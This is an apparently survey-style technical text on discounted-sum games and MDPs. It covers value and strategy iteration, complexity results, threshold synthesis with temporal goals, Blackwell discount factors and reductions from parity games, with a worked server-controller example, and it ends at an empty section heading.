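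The problem is connected to several other open questions. If it is decidable, so is membership in the set left after removing the middle fifth of an interval, then the middle fifth of each remaining piece, and so on. If it is undecidable, no algorithm can tell whether repeatedly applying a piecewise linear function to one given number ever produces another. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) proves that a question about games with discounted payoffs is at least as hard as this problem.

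### Random sequences

A month after their work on categorizers, Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) solved a probabilistic version of the problem of deciding whether some sequence hits the target. For every rational γ, they compute the exact probability that a random sequence from a finite Markov chain hits it. The computation takes time polynomial in the size of the chain and in the numerical values of the weights and denominators.

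Bertrand and colleagues look at the discounted sums of all the suffixes of a sequence, which are the gaps of the previous problem. A sequence that hits the target has either finitely or infinitely many different suffix sums. If there are finitely many, their denominators cannot grow, so a finite automaton can track them, and standard methods give the probability that it accepts. The sequences with infinitely many suffix sums are what make the original problem hard, and they prove that these sequences have probability zero in a finite Markov chain.

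The proof starts with a chain in which every state can reach every other. Suppose its discounted sum has a positive probability of exactly equaling some target, and let p be the highest such probability over all states and targets. For a state and target that achieve p, p is an average of the probabilities after each possible next step, with the target adjusted for that step. None of these probabilities can exceed p, so each must equal p. Repeating the argument shows that after any finite path from that state, the sum still needed is one that the chain can produce.

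Now suppose that some path from the same state has a total that differs by δ. After n steps, the sum this path goes on to produce differs from the sum needed by δ/γ^n. That difference grows without limit, but any two sums that the chain can produce are within a fixed distance of each other. So every path from that state has the same total, and a chain of this type can hit a target with positive probability only if every path hits it. The suffix sum then depends only on the current state, so there are finitely many suffix sums. The result carries over to arbitrary finite chains, because with probability 1 such a chain ends up in a part that it never leaves and in which every state can reach every other.

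If a chain flips a fair coin at every step to choose between 0 and 1, its discounted sum has probability zero of equaling any particular number. If it instead flips the coin only once, and then produces either 1, 0, 1, 0, … or only zeros, each of the two possible sums has probability 1/2.

Knowing the probability that a cost exactly equals a budget also makes it possible to estimate the probability that the cost exceeds it. The first n steps give a lower and an upper bound, but these do not converge to the same value if the chain has a positive probability of hitting the budget exactly. One can subtract that probability and examine more steps until the bounds are as close as required. It is not known whether the probability of exceeding the budget is always rational.

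In an MDP, the same method finds the highest probability of hitting a target with a finite-memory policy, but a policy with infinite memory can do better. Suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1 at every step, with γ = 2/3 and a target of 3/2. Since γ is above 1/2, some sequence hits the target, and a policy that follows it succeeds with probability 1. No repeating sequence has this sum, because the denominators of the gaps double at every step, so every finite-memory policy succeeds with probability 0. Computing the highest probability over all policies would solve the original target problem, so Bertrand and colleagues leave the general case open.

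## Discounted games and controller synthesis

In a discounted game, a controller picks its moves to maximize the discounted sum of rewards, and its environment picks moves to minimize it. The value of a state is the largest sum the controller can guarantee from there.

A server with three states (ready, exposed and down) illustrates such a game. When the server is ready, the controller chooses a mode for the next batch of requests. Safe mode earns 0.4 and leaves the server ready. Fast mode skips some checks and earns 1, but it leaves the server exposed. The environment then decides whether to let the server return to ready or to send a burst of traffic that takes it down. The only move from down is back to ready. Steps from exposed and down earn nothing.

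The optimality equation gives the value of each state in terms of its successors. If a move earns r and leads to s′, it is worth r + γV(s′). The controller takes the maximum over its moves and the environment the minimum. If chance picks the next state, V(s′) becomes an expected value. For the server,

V(ready) = max(0.4 + γV(ready), 1 + γV(exposed))

V(exposed) = min(γV(ready), γV(down))

V(down) = γV(ready)

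The right-hand sides define a contraction, so the equations have exactly one solution. At γ = 0.9, the values are 4 for ready, 3.24 for exposed and 3.6 for down. Safe mode is the better choice because it yields 0.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 4, while fast mode yields 1 + 0.9 × 3.24 = 3.92.

A shorter horizon reverses the choice. If the environment always sends a burst, fast mode earns 1 every three steps, for a total of 1/(1 − γ³), while safe mode earns a total of 0.4/(1 − γ). Fast mode earns more whenever γ is below about 0.823, so a designer who picked 0.8 would get a controller that the environment repeatedly disrupts.

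### Why memoryless strategies suffice

In this game neither player gains anything by remembering the past. At step k the rewards already earned are fixed, and the weights of all future rewards have shrunk by the same factor, γ^k, so the ranking of possible continuations is the same as at the start. This argument requires exponential weights, because under time-inconsistent weights such as 1/(i + 1) the ranking can change as the game proceeds.

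To prove that V is the value of the game, suppose the controller always picks a move that achieves the maximum in the optimality equation. Then each step satisfies V(s) ≤ r + γV(s′), whatever the environment does. Applying this inequality n times shows that V at the start is at most the discounted rewards of the first n steps plus γ^n times the value of the state reached. The last term tends to zero as n grows, so the strategy guarantees at least V. The same argument with the inequality reversed shows that the environment can prevent the controller from getting more than V.

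Once the values of a discounted game are known, one can find optimal strategies in linear time by comparing the moves at each state. This is an advantage over long-run averages, for which Dorfman and Zwick (2026) prove, in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, that knowing the values gives almost no help in finding the strategies. In the server example, the best long-run average is 0.4 from every state, so safe mode and fast mode both lead to a state of value 0.4. Comparing these values therefore does not rule out a controller that always chooses fast mode, even though it averages only a third.

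### Value iteration

Value iteration starts with a guess, usually 0 for every state, and applies the right-hand sides of the optimality equation again and again. After n rounds the numbers are the values of a game that stops after n steps. For the server at γ = 0.9:

| Round | Ready | Exposed | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 0.81 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.81 | 1.05 | 1.41 |
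| 10 | 2.84 | 2.08 | 2.44 |
| 56 | 3.99 | 3.23 | 3.59 |
| Limit | 4 | 3.24 | 3.6 |

In the first round, fast mode looks better because a one-step game leaves out later consequences. From the second round on, safe mode looks better. The strategy is therefore correct from the second round, but the values take 56 rounds to come within 0.01 of the correct ones.

Stopping as soon as the strategy looks settled is risky. At γ = 0.8, where fast mode is optimal, the first four rounds favour fast, safe, safe and fast. We therefore need a bound on the error. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after step n is worth at most γ^n/(1 − γ), so the error after n rounds is at most this amount. Multiplying the values by 1 − γ, so that they too lie between 0 and 1, lowers the bound to γ^n.

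| γ | Rounds for an error of at most 0.01 | Rounds if values are scaled to [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 917 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 11,508 | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 138,149 | 46,050 |

Making the horizon ten times longer requires ten times as many rounds in the last column, and somewhat more than ten times as many in the middle column, where the values also grow.

A small error in the values can cause a larger loss when a controller uses them to choose its moves. If the values are off by at most ε, a controller that picks the moves that look best can lose up to 2γε/(1 − γ) compared with the optimum. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 1.98, out of a possible total of 100.

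### Strategy iteration

Strategy iteration works on strategies instead of numbers. It fixes a strategy for the controller, computes the environment's best reply and the resulting values, and then switches the controller's move at every state where another move looks better under these values. It repeats these steps until no switch helps. It is often called policy iteration, for games as well as for MDPs.

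If the server's controller starts with fast mode, the environment's best reply is to send a burst every time, which gives values of 3.69 for ready, 2.99 for exposed and 3.32 for down. Using safe mode once and then returning to the old strategy would be worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 3.69 = 3.72, which is more than 3.69, so the controller switches to safe mode. The new values are 4, 3.24 and 3.6. A single use of fast mode would now be worth 3.92, which is less than 4, so the controller does not switch again. The method finds the exact values after one switch, whereas value iteration only approaches them.

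Each switch raises the values, and there are finitely many memoryless strategies, so the method always ends. How quickly it ends remained an open question for decades. Yinyu Ye showed in 2011 that the method is strongly polynomial for MDPs with a fixed discount factor, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the numbers of states and moves and does not depend on the size of the rewards or probabilities. Thomas Dueholm Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick extended this result to turn-based stochastic games in 2013.

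The loss of a move is the amount by which its value falls short of that of the best move at the same state, assuming both players play optimally afterwards. At γ = 0.9, fast mode has a loss of 4 − 3.916 = 0.084. A controller that uses fast mode every time incurs this loss every three steps, and the discounted sum of these losses is 0.31, the difference between 4 and 3.69.

Let D be the largest shortfall, over all states, of the current strategy. A discounted sum of losses is at most the largest loss divided by 1 − γ, so the strategy must contain a move with a loss of at least (1 − γ)D. Any later strategy that still used this move would have a shortfall of at least (1 − γ)D. Each round of strategy iteration multiplies the largest shortfall by at most γ, so after k rounds it is at most γ^k D. Once γ^k is below 1 − γ, no later strategy can use the move.

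That takes at most 22 rounds at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 6,905 at 0.999. A game with m moves needs at most m times as many rounds. This bound does not depend on the rewards, but it still grows with the horizon.

### When the discount factor is part of the input

For a fixed γ, these numbers are constants and the problem is solved in theory. The problem is harder when γ is part of the input, because a bound proportional to the horizon is then exponential in the number of digits of γ, as with the automata for discounted LTL.

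This is a weakness of policy iteration itself, not only of the proof. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) reports that recent work has found MDPs on which policy iteration takes exponentially many rounds in the number of states when γ is part of the input. Other methods can still solve MDPs in polynomial time, because the optimality equation of an MDP contains only maxima and can be rewritten as a linear program. This rewriting fails for games, whose optimality equations mix maxima with minima.

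Deciding whether the value reaches a given threshold is in both NP and coNP, because a memoryless strategy for the controller is a short proof of "yes" and one for the environment is a short proof of "no". The problem is therefore unlikely to be NP-complete, but no polynomial algorithm for it is known. As of July 2026, the fastest randomised method was the one that Zwick (2026) analysed in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games*. Its running time was subexponential, which is still far above any polynomial.

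Theorists care about discount factors γ extremely close to 1 because parity and mean-payoff games reduce to discounted games with such factors. An algorithm that solves discounted games efficiently for every γ would therefore solve parity and mean-payoff games efficiently too.

### Why hard instances are rare

In practice, policy iteration and value iteration are both fast. Loff and Skomra (2026), in *Smoothed Analysis of Policy Iteration and Value Iteration*, compare this to linear programming in the 1970s, when the simplex method worked well on real problems but took exponential time on some artificial ones. Smoothed analysis later explained the discrepancy by measuring how long the algorithm takes when a little random noise is added to the worst input an adversary can choose.

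For games, an adversary chooses the graph and rewards between −1 and 1, and independent noise is then added to each reward. Loff and Skomra prove that if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation ρ, a version of strategy iteration and a value iteration method both take time polynomial in the number of states and 1/ρ, with high probability. Their earlier result for strategy iteration covered only graphs in which the two players cannot trap each other in separate regions.

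Asadi and colleagues independently removed this restriction and also bounded the expected running time. This is a stronger guarantee than being fast on most inputs, because an algorithm could be fast on 99.9 per cent of the noisy inputs and so slow on the rest that its average running time was exponential. The algorithm cannot avoid the slow cases by drawing new noise.

The server example helps explain why noise helps. If safe mode earned 0.334 per step instead of 0.4, barely more than fast mode's average of one third, it would become optimal only at about γ = 0.998, and a solver would need a horizon of some 500 steps to detect the difference. Even closer ties push the critical γ further towards 1. Random noise seldom leaves a tie that close, so for most noisy games, solving with a moderate horizon finds the strategy that is optimal for all longer ones. The algorithm of Asadi and colleagues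 therefore restarts with increasing discount factors, 1 − e^(−k) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which gives 0.63, 0.86, 0.95 and higher.

These results cover only deterministic games. Asadi and colleagues cite an existing lower bound showing that policy iteration on MDPs can take more than polynomial time even after smoothing, so the same approach cannot work for stochastic games. Synthesizing a controller that must handle random crashes therefore has no such guarantee, however well strategy iteration usually performs on that problem.

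### The quasipolynomial algorithm

October 2026 brought a large improvement in the worst case. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, found a deterministic way to approximate the fixpoint of any contraction of the kind that discounting produces. Quasipolynomial means that the exponent in the running time grows with the size of the input, but only like a power of its logarithm. For a game with d states and an error of at most ε, the number of operations is at most

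(log 1/((1 − γ)ε))^(C log² d)

for some constant C. The horizon 1/(1 − γ) now enters only through its logarithm. Value iteration needs a number of rounds proportional to the horizon itself.

The algorithm keeps a box that contains the solution, with one side for each state. Every side initially runs from 0 to 1. Each round cuts an eighth off every side, so 35 rounds shrink the sides below 0.01 whatever γ is. The hard part is deciding which end of each side to cut without losing the solution. If the solution is near the lower end, the cut must come from the upper end, and if it is in the middle, the cut can come from either end.

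To find which ends of the box's sides are near the solution, the algorithm sorts the states by the length of their sides, fixes one half at the centre of the box, solves the smaller problem for the other half, and then swaps the halves. It combines the two answers and compares the result with what one more application of the equation gives. This comparison is reliable only for ends that are extremely near the solution. Boosting, a machine learning technique that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one by weighted voting, extends this distance to an eighth of the side. A naive way of extending it would take a number of steps at least proportional to the horizon, which would undo the gain.

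What this solves depends on the type of game:

| Game | What the algorithm delivers in quasipolynomial time |
|---|---|
| Turn-based stochastic games with reachability, discounted, mean-payoff or parity goals | exact solutions |
| Deterministic mean-payoff games and parity games | exact solutions |
| Discounted games with simultaneous moves | approximate values |

Known reductions give the exact solutions, because in turn-based games a sufficiently good approximation determines the exact answer. Parity games have had a quasipolynomial algorithm since 2017, so that bound is not new. A November 2025 preprint announced a polynomial algorithm, but about a year later Soleymani and Farina still gave quasipolynomial time as the established bound.

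At about the same time, OpenAI released a broad collection of mathematics preprints, among them quasipolynomial algorithms for deterministic and stochastic mean-payoff games and for mean-payoff parity games, which combine a temporal goal with a long-run average. This appears to be the release of 722 manuscripts that Fortnow (2026) describes in *Open No More*. The OpenAI algorithms use the fact that, in games, raising the value of a state's successor never lowers the value of the state itself. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm does not need this property and works for any contraction.

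None of this gives engineers a faster solver yet. For a game with three states, Soleymani and Farina's general bound on the number of boosting rounds exceeds 10^29, whereas strategy iteration solved the server example after one switch. The bound is surely pessimistic, but the result matters because it bears on how hard the problem is. The remaining gap is between quasipolynomial and polynomial time. In *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (November 2026), Asadi and Chatterjee still called a polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based stochastic games a major open problem.

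### Simultaneous moves

Components that run in lockstep choose their moves at the same time, as in the bit-matching game, and their optimal strategies may have to be random. The values can also be irrational, so the last row of the table gives only approximations.

A small game shows how this happens. Both players pick a bit. If the bits differ, the controller receives 1 and the game ends. If both are 1, it ends with nothing. If both are 0, they play again, with the value discounted by γ. The best mixture for the controller yields v = 1/(2 − γv), so

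v = (1 − √(1 − γ))/γ

At γ = 1/2 this is 2 − √2, or about 0.586. It is irrational even though every number in the game is rational, so a finite decimal can only approximate it.

Asadi and Chatterjee prove that approximating the values of simultaneous-move games is in TFNP, the class of problems that always have an answer checkable in polynomial time. They focus on long-run averages and reachability, and prove their results using discounted games. The discount factors they need can be double exponentially close to 1, so that the number of digits in γ is exponential in the size of the game. The quasipolynomial algorithm does not help in such cases, because log 1/(1 − γ) is also exponential. They also show that deciding exactly whether a long-run average or a reachability probability reaches a given threshold reduces to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a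 real solution.

### Meeting a threshold instead of optimising

Often nobody needs the best controller. It is enough that the discounted sum reaches some threshold t on every trace, and the gap from the comparison of discounted sums turns this into a classical game. Let q be the sum that the controller still has to earn, in the units of the current step. It starts at t, and after a reward r it becomes

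q′ = (q − r)/γ

With rewards between 0 and 1, the controller has failed once q, the value still needed, exceeds 1/(1 − γ), because future rewards can't be worth more than that. If q never exceeds this bound, the trace is worth at least t, because a shortfall of q at step n counts as only γ^n q at the start, which tends to 0 as n grows. Requiring a trace to be worth at least t is therefore a safety property.

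For the server at γ = 0.9 with t = 3.9, q falls in safe mode from 3.9 to 3.889, then to 3.877 and so on, slowly at first and then faster, and drops below 0 after 36 steps. The controller has then accumulated the required 3.9, and any action is allowed from that point on. With t = 4, the optimum, q stays at 4 forever, so the controller's choices are always restricted.

Like the gap in a discounted-sum automaton, q is sure to take finitely many values only if 1/γ is an integer, which makes the horizon too short to be useful. Rounding q up to a fixed grid at every step again makes the number of values finite. A strategy that keeps the rounded q within the bound also keeps the true q within it, so every controller the procedure finds meets the threshold. The procedure may miss controllers that only just meet the threshold, but if the roundings add up to at most ε, it will find a controller whenever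 one exists that can guarantee t + ε.

The game needs a copy of each state for each grid value, and the number of values again grows with the horizon. With ε = 0.1, the grid needs about 900 values at γ = 0.9, 99,000 at 0.99 and 10 million at 0.999. The number grows with the square of the horizon if ε stays the same, and in proportion to the horizon if ε is a fixed share of the largest possible sum.

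### Adding a temporal goal

The threshold version is most useful when the specification also contains a temporal goal. For example, the server's controller might have another move in the ready state, a backup, which earns nothing and leaves the server ready. The specification requires infinitely many backups and as much discounted reward as possible.

This specification has no optimal controller because, like the formula G_η F p, it rewards delay. A backup at step 10 lowers the discounted value by 0.4 × 0.9^10, or 0.14, while one at step 100 lowers it by only 0.00001. Memoryless strategies also fail, because a controller that makes the same choice every time it is ready either always backs up or never does. An algorithm that runs value iteration and then picks the best moves will return a controller that stays in safe mode forever, which violates the temporal goal.

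The difficulty disappears when the threshold is 3.9. One combines the game on q with an automaton for the temporal goal, as in ordinary synthesis, and looks for a strategy that keeps q within its bound and satisfies the automaton. A controller could use safe mode for 36 steps and then make a backup every other step. It could also make a backup every 17 steps from the start, which gives a value of 3.91. The specification accepts both, though most engineers would prefer the second. Any required backup frequency has to be written into the temporal goal, because the discounted part does not enforce one.

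Bansal, Kavraki, Vardi and Wells took this route in *Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals* (2022). They used approximation to extend the comparator method from integer to fractional values of 1/γ. This gave them a sound algorithm for LTL goals combined with discounted rewards, which earlier attempts to combine LTL synthesis with optimisation had not produced. They tested the algorithm on robot planning problems.

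### Combined goals under chance

When outcomes also depend on chance, it is hardly reasonable to require every trace to meet a threshold. The natural requirement is to satisfy the temporal goal with probability 1 and earn a high expected reward. Stochastic Rabin games are a general setting for this. A Rabin condition is a list of pairs of sets, and a trace satisfies it if, for at least one pair, it visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. Every omega-regular goal can be expressed as a Rabin condition.

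The controller pursues the reward first and the Rabin condition afterwards. Let W be the set of states from which it can satisfy the Rabin condition with probability 1. A controller that risks leaving W cannot guarantee the condition, so the solution removes the moves that could lead out of W. Solving the discounted game on what remains gives an upper limit on the reward. To come close to this limit, the controller plays the reward-maximising strategy for n steps and then switches permanently to a strategy that satisfies the Rabin condition. It still satisfies the condition with probability 1, because the condition does not depend on any finite beginning and the game is still in W. The switch reduces the reward by at most γ^n/(1 − γ).

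This is the same bound as in value iteration. It guarantees that the controller stays within 0.01 of the limit if it pursues only reward for the first 66 steps at γ = 0.9, or the first 11,508 steps at γ = 0.999, before turning to the temporal goal.

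## What changes as the discount factor approaches one

Suppose a controller can have either a single reward of 1 now or a reward of 0.1 at every step from now on. The stream is worth 0.1/(1 − γ), so it is better only when γ exceeds 0.9. Smaller rewards need a longer horizon, and at 0.001 per step the stream is better only when γ exceeds 0.999. Under the mean payoff, every such stream ranks above the single reward, however small its rewards, because one reward does not affect a long-run average. Büchi properties likewise do not depend on finite beginnings. Whether a discounted specification can replace an undiscounted one therefore depends on whether its ranking of behaviours stops changing as γ rises, and at what point.

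### Why preferences stop flipping

Some preferences between actions flip more than once as the discount factor approaches one. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives as an example an MDP with a single decision between three actions.

| Action | Rewards | Value | Optimal for |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, then 0 forever | 1 | γ up to 1/4, and from 1/2 on |
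| Second | 0, 6, −8, then 0 forever | 6γ − 8γ² | γ from 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Third | 0, 8/3, −16/9, then 0 forever | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² | γ = 3/4 only, tied with the first |

The preference between two actions can flip any number of times as γ increases. If one action earns 1 at once and the other earns a finite sequence of rewards, the value of the second is a polynomial in γ, whose coefficients can be chosen to make it cross 1 at any given values of γ. Rewards of about 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60 give flips at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The choice matters little here, though, since the values of the two actions never differ by more than 0.005 between the first flip and the last.

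Each finite MDP still has only finitely many flips. Under a memoryless policy, each state's value equals its reward plus γ times the average value of its successors. Solving these linear equations gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. In the server game, safe mode and fast mode have equal value when 0.4(1 + γ + γ²) = 1, whose only root between 0 and 1 is the flip at 0.823.

The difference between two such ratios is also a ratio of polynomials, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at finitely many points. A finite MDP has finitely many states and memoryless policies, so it has only finitely many flips. Above the last flip no ranking changes, so a policy that is optimal at one γ is optimal at every larger one and is called Blackwell optimal. This is essentially Blackwell's argument of 1962, which Liggett and Lippman extended to turn-based stochastic games in 1969.

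### The Blackwell discount factor

In the three-action example only the first action is Blackwell optimal, and it is optimal at every γ from 1/2 on. Solving the MDP at a γ above 1/2 can still give a policy that is not Blackwell optimal. At γ = 3/4 an algorithm may return the third action, which is as good as the first there but worse at all nearby values of γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik found statements in several papers to the effect that any γ above such a threshold is enough. They therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest number above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, which is 3/4 in this example.

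Anyone who knows this number, or an upper bound on it, can find a Blackwell optimal policy by solving one discounted MDP. Earlier methods used power series or a long sequence of nested equations, and Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no public implementation of either.

Their upper bound comes from a fact about polynomials. If the rewards and probabilities are fractions, every flip is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. This polynomial also has a root at γ = 1, and two different roots of such a polynomial cannot lie arbitrarily close together. Take n states, probabilities and rewards that are multiples of 1/m, and rewards no larger than R/m in size. The Blackwell discount factor is then less than

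1 − 1/(2N^(N/2+2) · (L + 1)^N), where N = 2n − 1 and L = 2nR · m^(2n) · 4^n.

The choice between a reward of 1 now and 0.1 per step can be modeled with two states. Multiplying the rewards by ten makes them whole numbers, so n = 2, m = 1 and R = 10. The formula then gives a γ of about 1 − 4 × 10^(−11), although the optimal choice changes only at γ = 0.9. Linear programming can still solve the problem at that γ, but value iteration would take over a hundred billion rounds.

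### The thresholds of October 2026

Much of that closeness to 1 came from the method of proof. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) compares only policies that differ at a single state, which is enough because a policy that no single change can improve is optimal. It also replaces γ with the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which tends to 0 as γ tends to 1, so the proof only has to bound the roots away from 0. When ρ is tiny, the first nonzero term of the polynomial, whose coefficient is at least 1 in absolute value, outweighs all the later terms combined. If the largest absolute value of any coefficient is H, no positive root lies below 1/(2H). For the payment and the stream, the polynomial is 9ρ − 1, whose root of 1/9 is above the bound of 1/18.

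For n states, whole-number rewards of size at most W and probabilities that are multiples of 1/M, they obtain

1/ρ ≤ 4W · M^(n−1) · C

at the Blackwell threshold, where C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 objects, rounded down. Since 1/ρ is the effective horizon minus one step, this is a bound on the horizon. In the two-state example it is 4 × 10 × 3 = 120, so any γ above 0.992 is safe. The bound also covers turn-based stochastic games. For the server game, with its rewards scaled to 2 and 5, it happens to be 120 again.

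The factor M^(n−1) makes the horizon exponential in the number of states, and Allamigeon and colleagues show that an exponential horizon can be necessary in systems with chance. Their example minimises costs, but is restated here with rewards to maximise. In the starting state, a controller can do nothing, or earn 1 and run a risk. Six bad draws in a row, each with probability 1/10, take the system to a state where it loses 1 at every step forever, while any good draw returns it to the start. Each gain of 1 therefore carries a one-in-a-million chance of permanent loss. Taking the risk is optimal until the horizon reaches about a million steps, at γ ≈ 0.999999. The example has seven states, and the general bound for systems of this size is 280 million steps. It is an open problem whether the extra factor is necessary.

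For deterministic systems, the required horizon grows more slowly in the worst case. With rewards of bounded size, it grows no faster than exp(c√n · log n), and in the worst known examples it grows like exp(c′(n log n)^(1/3)), where c and c′ are constants. Allamigeon and colleagues think that closing this gap will probably require progress on how many times a polynomial with small integer coefficients can have 1 as a root. They also repair some bounds in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025), which relied on a number theory theorem whose published statement lacked a condition.

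### The mean payoff as a limit

The normalised value is the discounted sum multiplied by 1 − γ. As γ approaches 1, its weights become smaller and more nearly equal. On a trace that ends in a loop, the normalised value tends to the mean payoff, the average reward around the loop.

| Trace | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for 100 steps, then 0 forever | 1.000 | 0.634 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0 |
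| 0 for 100 steps, then 1 forever | 0.000 | 0.366 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, repeated forever (fast mode) | 0.369 | 0.337 | 0.334 | 0.333 | 1/3 |

The first two traces change places at about γ = 0.993.

For deterministic turn-based games, Asadi and colleagues bound the error at a fixed γ. Above the Blackwell threshold, the discounted value of a state in a game with n states is g/(1 − γ) + w, where g is the state's mean payoff and the absolute value of w is at most 4n times the largest absolute reward. The term w accounts for the effect of the early rewards and the order of rewards within the loop, compared with a steady reward of g per step. If no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, multiplying by 1 − γ puts the normalised value within 4n(1 − γ) of the mean payoff. With 1,000 states, this bound guarantees an error of at most 0.01 once the horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at least 400,000 steps,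 provided γ is also above the Blackwell threshold.

On a trace that never settles into a loop, the long-run average may not exist. If blocks of 1s and 0s alternate and each block is twice as long as the last, the running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Dorfman and Zwick therefore define the outcome of a mean-payoff game as the upper limit of the running averages. Choosing the upper limit over the lower hardly matters in their games, because both players have optimal memoryless strategies, which always lead to a loop.

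Every Blackwell optimal policy also maximises the mean payoff, but the converse fails. Gimbert and Zielonka recall Blackwell's reason for wanting a stricter criterion. A trace of only 1s and a trace with a long run of 0s before the 1s have the same mean payoff, yet anyone would choose the first. The first trace is also better under Blackwell optimality, since its discounted sum is higher at every γ. A series of intermediate criteria breaks ties in the mean payoff by the advantage gained early in the trace, then breaks the remaining ties by finer comparisons.

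In a deterministic game, getting the mean payoff right takes a much shorter horizon than full Blackwell optimality may require. For 100 states and whole-number rewards up to 10, Zwick and Paterson's 1996 bound gives a horizon of 80 million steps, and the new bound by Allamigeon and colleagues gives 6.7 million. This advantage disappears when transitions are random. In the seven-state example, the risky policy has a mean payoff of −1 because the permanent loss is certain to happen eventually, yet a discounted controller prefers that policy up to a horizon of a million steps.

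### Discount factors that depend on priority

The mean payoff cannot replace a Büchi property. If each visit to the set B earns 1, the normalised value tends to the share of time the trace spends in B. This share is 1/2 if the trace visits B every other step and 0.0001 if it visits every 10,000 steps, but both traces fully satisfy the Büchi property.

Parity conditions generalise Büchi properties. Each state has a positive integer as its priority, and a trace satisfies the condition if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. The Büchi property is the case where states in B have priority 2 and all others have priority 3.

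The 2003 paper that introduced discounting to systems theory contained the first hint that parity games are limits of discounted games, provided that different states have different discount factors. Gimbert and Zielonka (2006), in *Deterministic Priority Mean-Payoff Games as Limits of Discounted Games*, developed the idea for games without chance, and their 2010 paper extended it to turn-based stochastic games. In its simplest form, a state of priority p has the discount factor

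1 − (1 − t)^p

where t is a single parameter that approaches 1. At t = 0.99, the discount factors for priorities 1, 2 and 3 are 0.99, 0.9999 and 0.999999.

The stopping interpretation shows why this works. At t = 0.99, play stops with probability 1 in 10,000 on each visit to a state of priority 2, and 1 in a million on each visit to a state of priority 3. The controller receives 1 if play stops at an even priority and 0 if it stops at an odd one. A visit to B is a hundred times as likely to end play as a visit to any other state. This ratio grows without limit as t approaches 1, so when t is close enough to 1, play will most likely stop at B even if visits to B are rare.

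| | B every 2 steps | B every 100 steps | B every 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same γ for all states, in the limit | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| By priority, t = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| By priority, t = 0.9999 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| By priority, t = 0.999999 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| By priority, in the limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The discount factors could instead go to 1 in sequence. Gimbert and Zielonka note that this is easier to analyse but breaks the link between optimal strategies in the discounted game and in the limit game. They prove that the link holds when all the factors move together at different speeds. The values are again ratios of polynomials, now in t, so some memoryless strategies are optimal for every t close enough to 1. These strategies are also optimal in the limit game, and the discounted values converge to its values. They left open how close t must be to 1.

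With arbitrary rewards, the limit combines parity and mean payoff. It is the average reward over the states whose priority is the smallest that occurs infinitely often. If all priorities are equal, this is the ordinary mean payoff. If states with even priorities have reward 1 and those with odd priorities have reward 0, it is the parity condition.

Here too the limit loses some distinctions. In one of their games, the controller owns a state of priority 1 and the opponent owns a state of priority 2. The controller can stay or move to the opponent's state, and the opponent's best reply is to return immediately to the controller's state. Priority 1 recurs either way, so the controller loses the parity game whatever it does, and both strategies count as optimal. With discounting at t = 0.99, staying is worth 0 and moving is worth about 0.01, so only moving is Blackwell optimal. Moving is also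 the sensible choice in practice, because it gives the opponent a chance to make a mistake.

### From parity games to discounted games

One can also solve a parity game with a single discount factor by putting the priorities into the rewards. Soleymani and Farina trace the first step, from parity to mean payoff, to a 1998 paper by Jurdziński. In a game with n states and priorities from 1 to d, a state of priority p earns n^(d−p) if p is even and loses the same amount if p is odd. Each priority then outweighs all larger ones, because a loop that visits no state twice has at most n − 1 other states, and each one with a larger priority counts at most 1/n as much. The total reward around such a loop is therefore positive exactly when its smallest priority is even. Memoryless strategies lead to loops of this kind, so the controller wins the parity game exactly when it can guarantee a positive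 mean payoff.

For the Büchi property in a game with four states, each state in B has a reward of 4 and every other state has a reward of −1. A loop through all four states that visits B once has a total reward of 4 − 3 = 1, and a loop that avoids B has a negative total.

The second step replaces the mean payoff with a discounted sum with γ above the mean-payoff threshold. For the four-state game, the bound of Allamigeon and colleagues is 1/ρ ≤ 160, so every strategy that is optimal at a γ above 0.994 also wins the parity game wherever the controller can win. The rewards grow quickly with the number of priorities, and the horizon grows with the rewards. For 20 states and six priorities, the largest reward is 3.2 million and the bound on the horizon is 17 billion steps. The reduction still takes polynomial time because the number of digits in γ stays moderate.

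The last step treats γ as the probability of continuing, which turns a discounted game into a stochastic game whose outcome depends only on where play ends. Andersson and Miltersen showed that, for turn-based games with chance, parity, mean-payoff and discounted games all reduce to one another, so they are equally hard up to polynomial factors. Gimbert and Zielonka describe a reduction from discounted to mean-payoff games. Play still stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, but it then moves to a copy of the current state that gives the same reward forever, instead of to an absorbing state with zero reward. The mean payoff of the new game equals the normalised discounted value of the old one.

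### No single factor for every system

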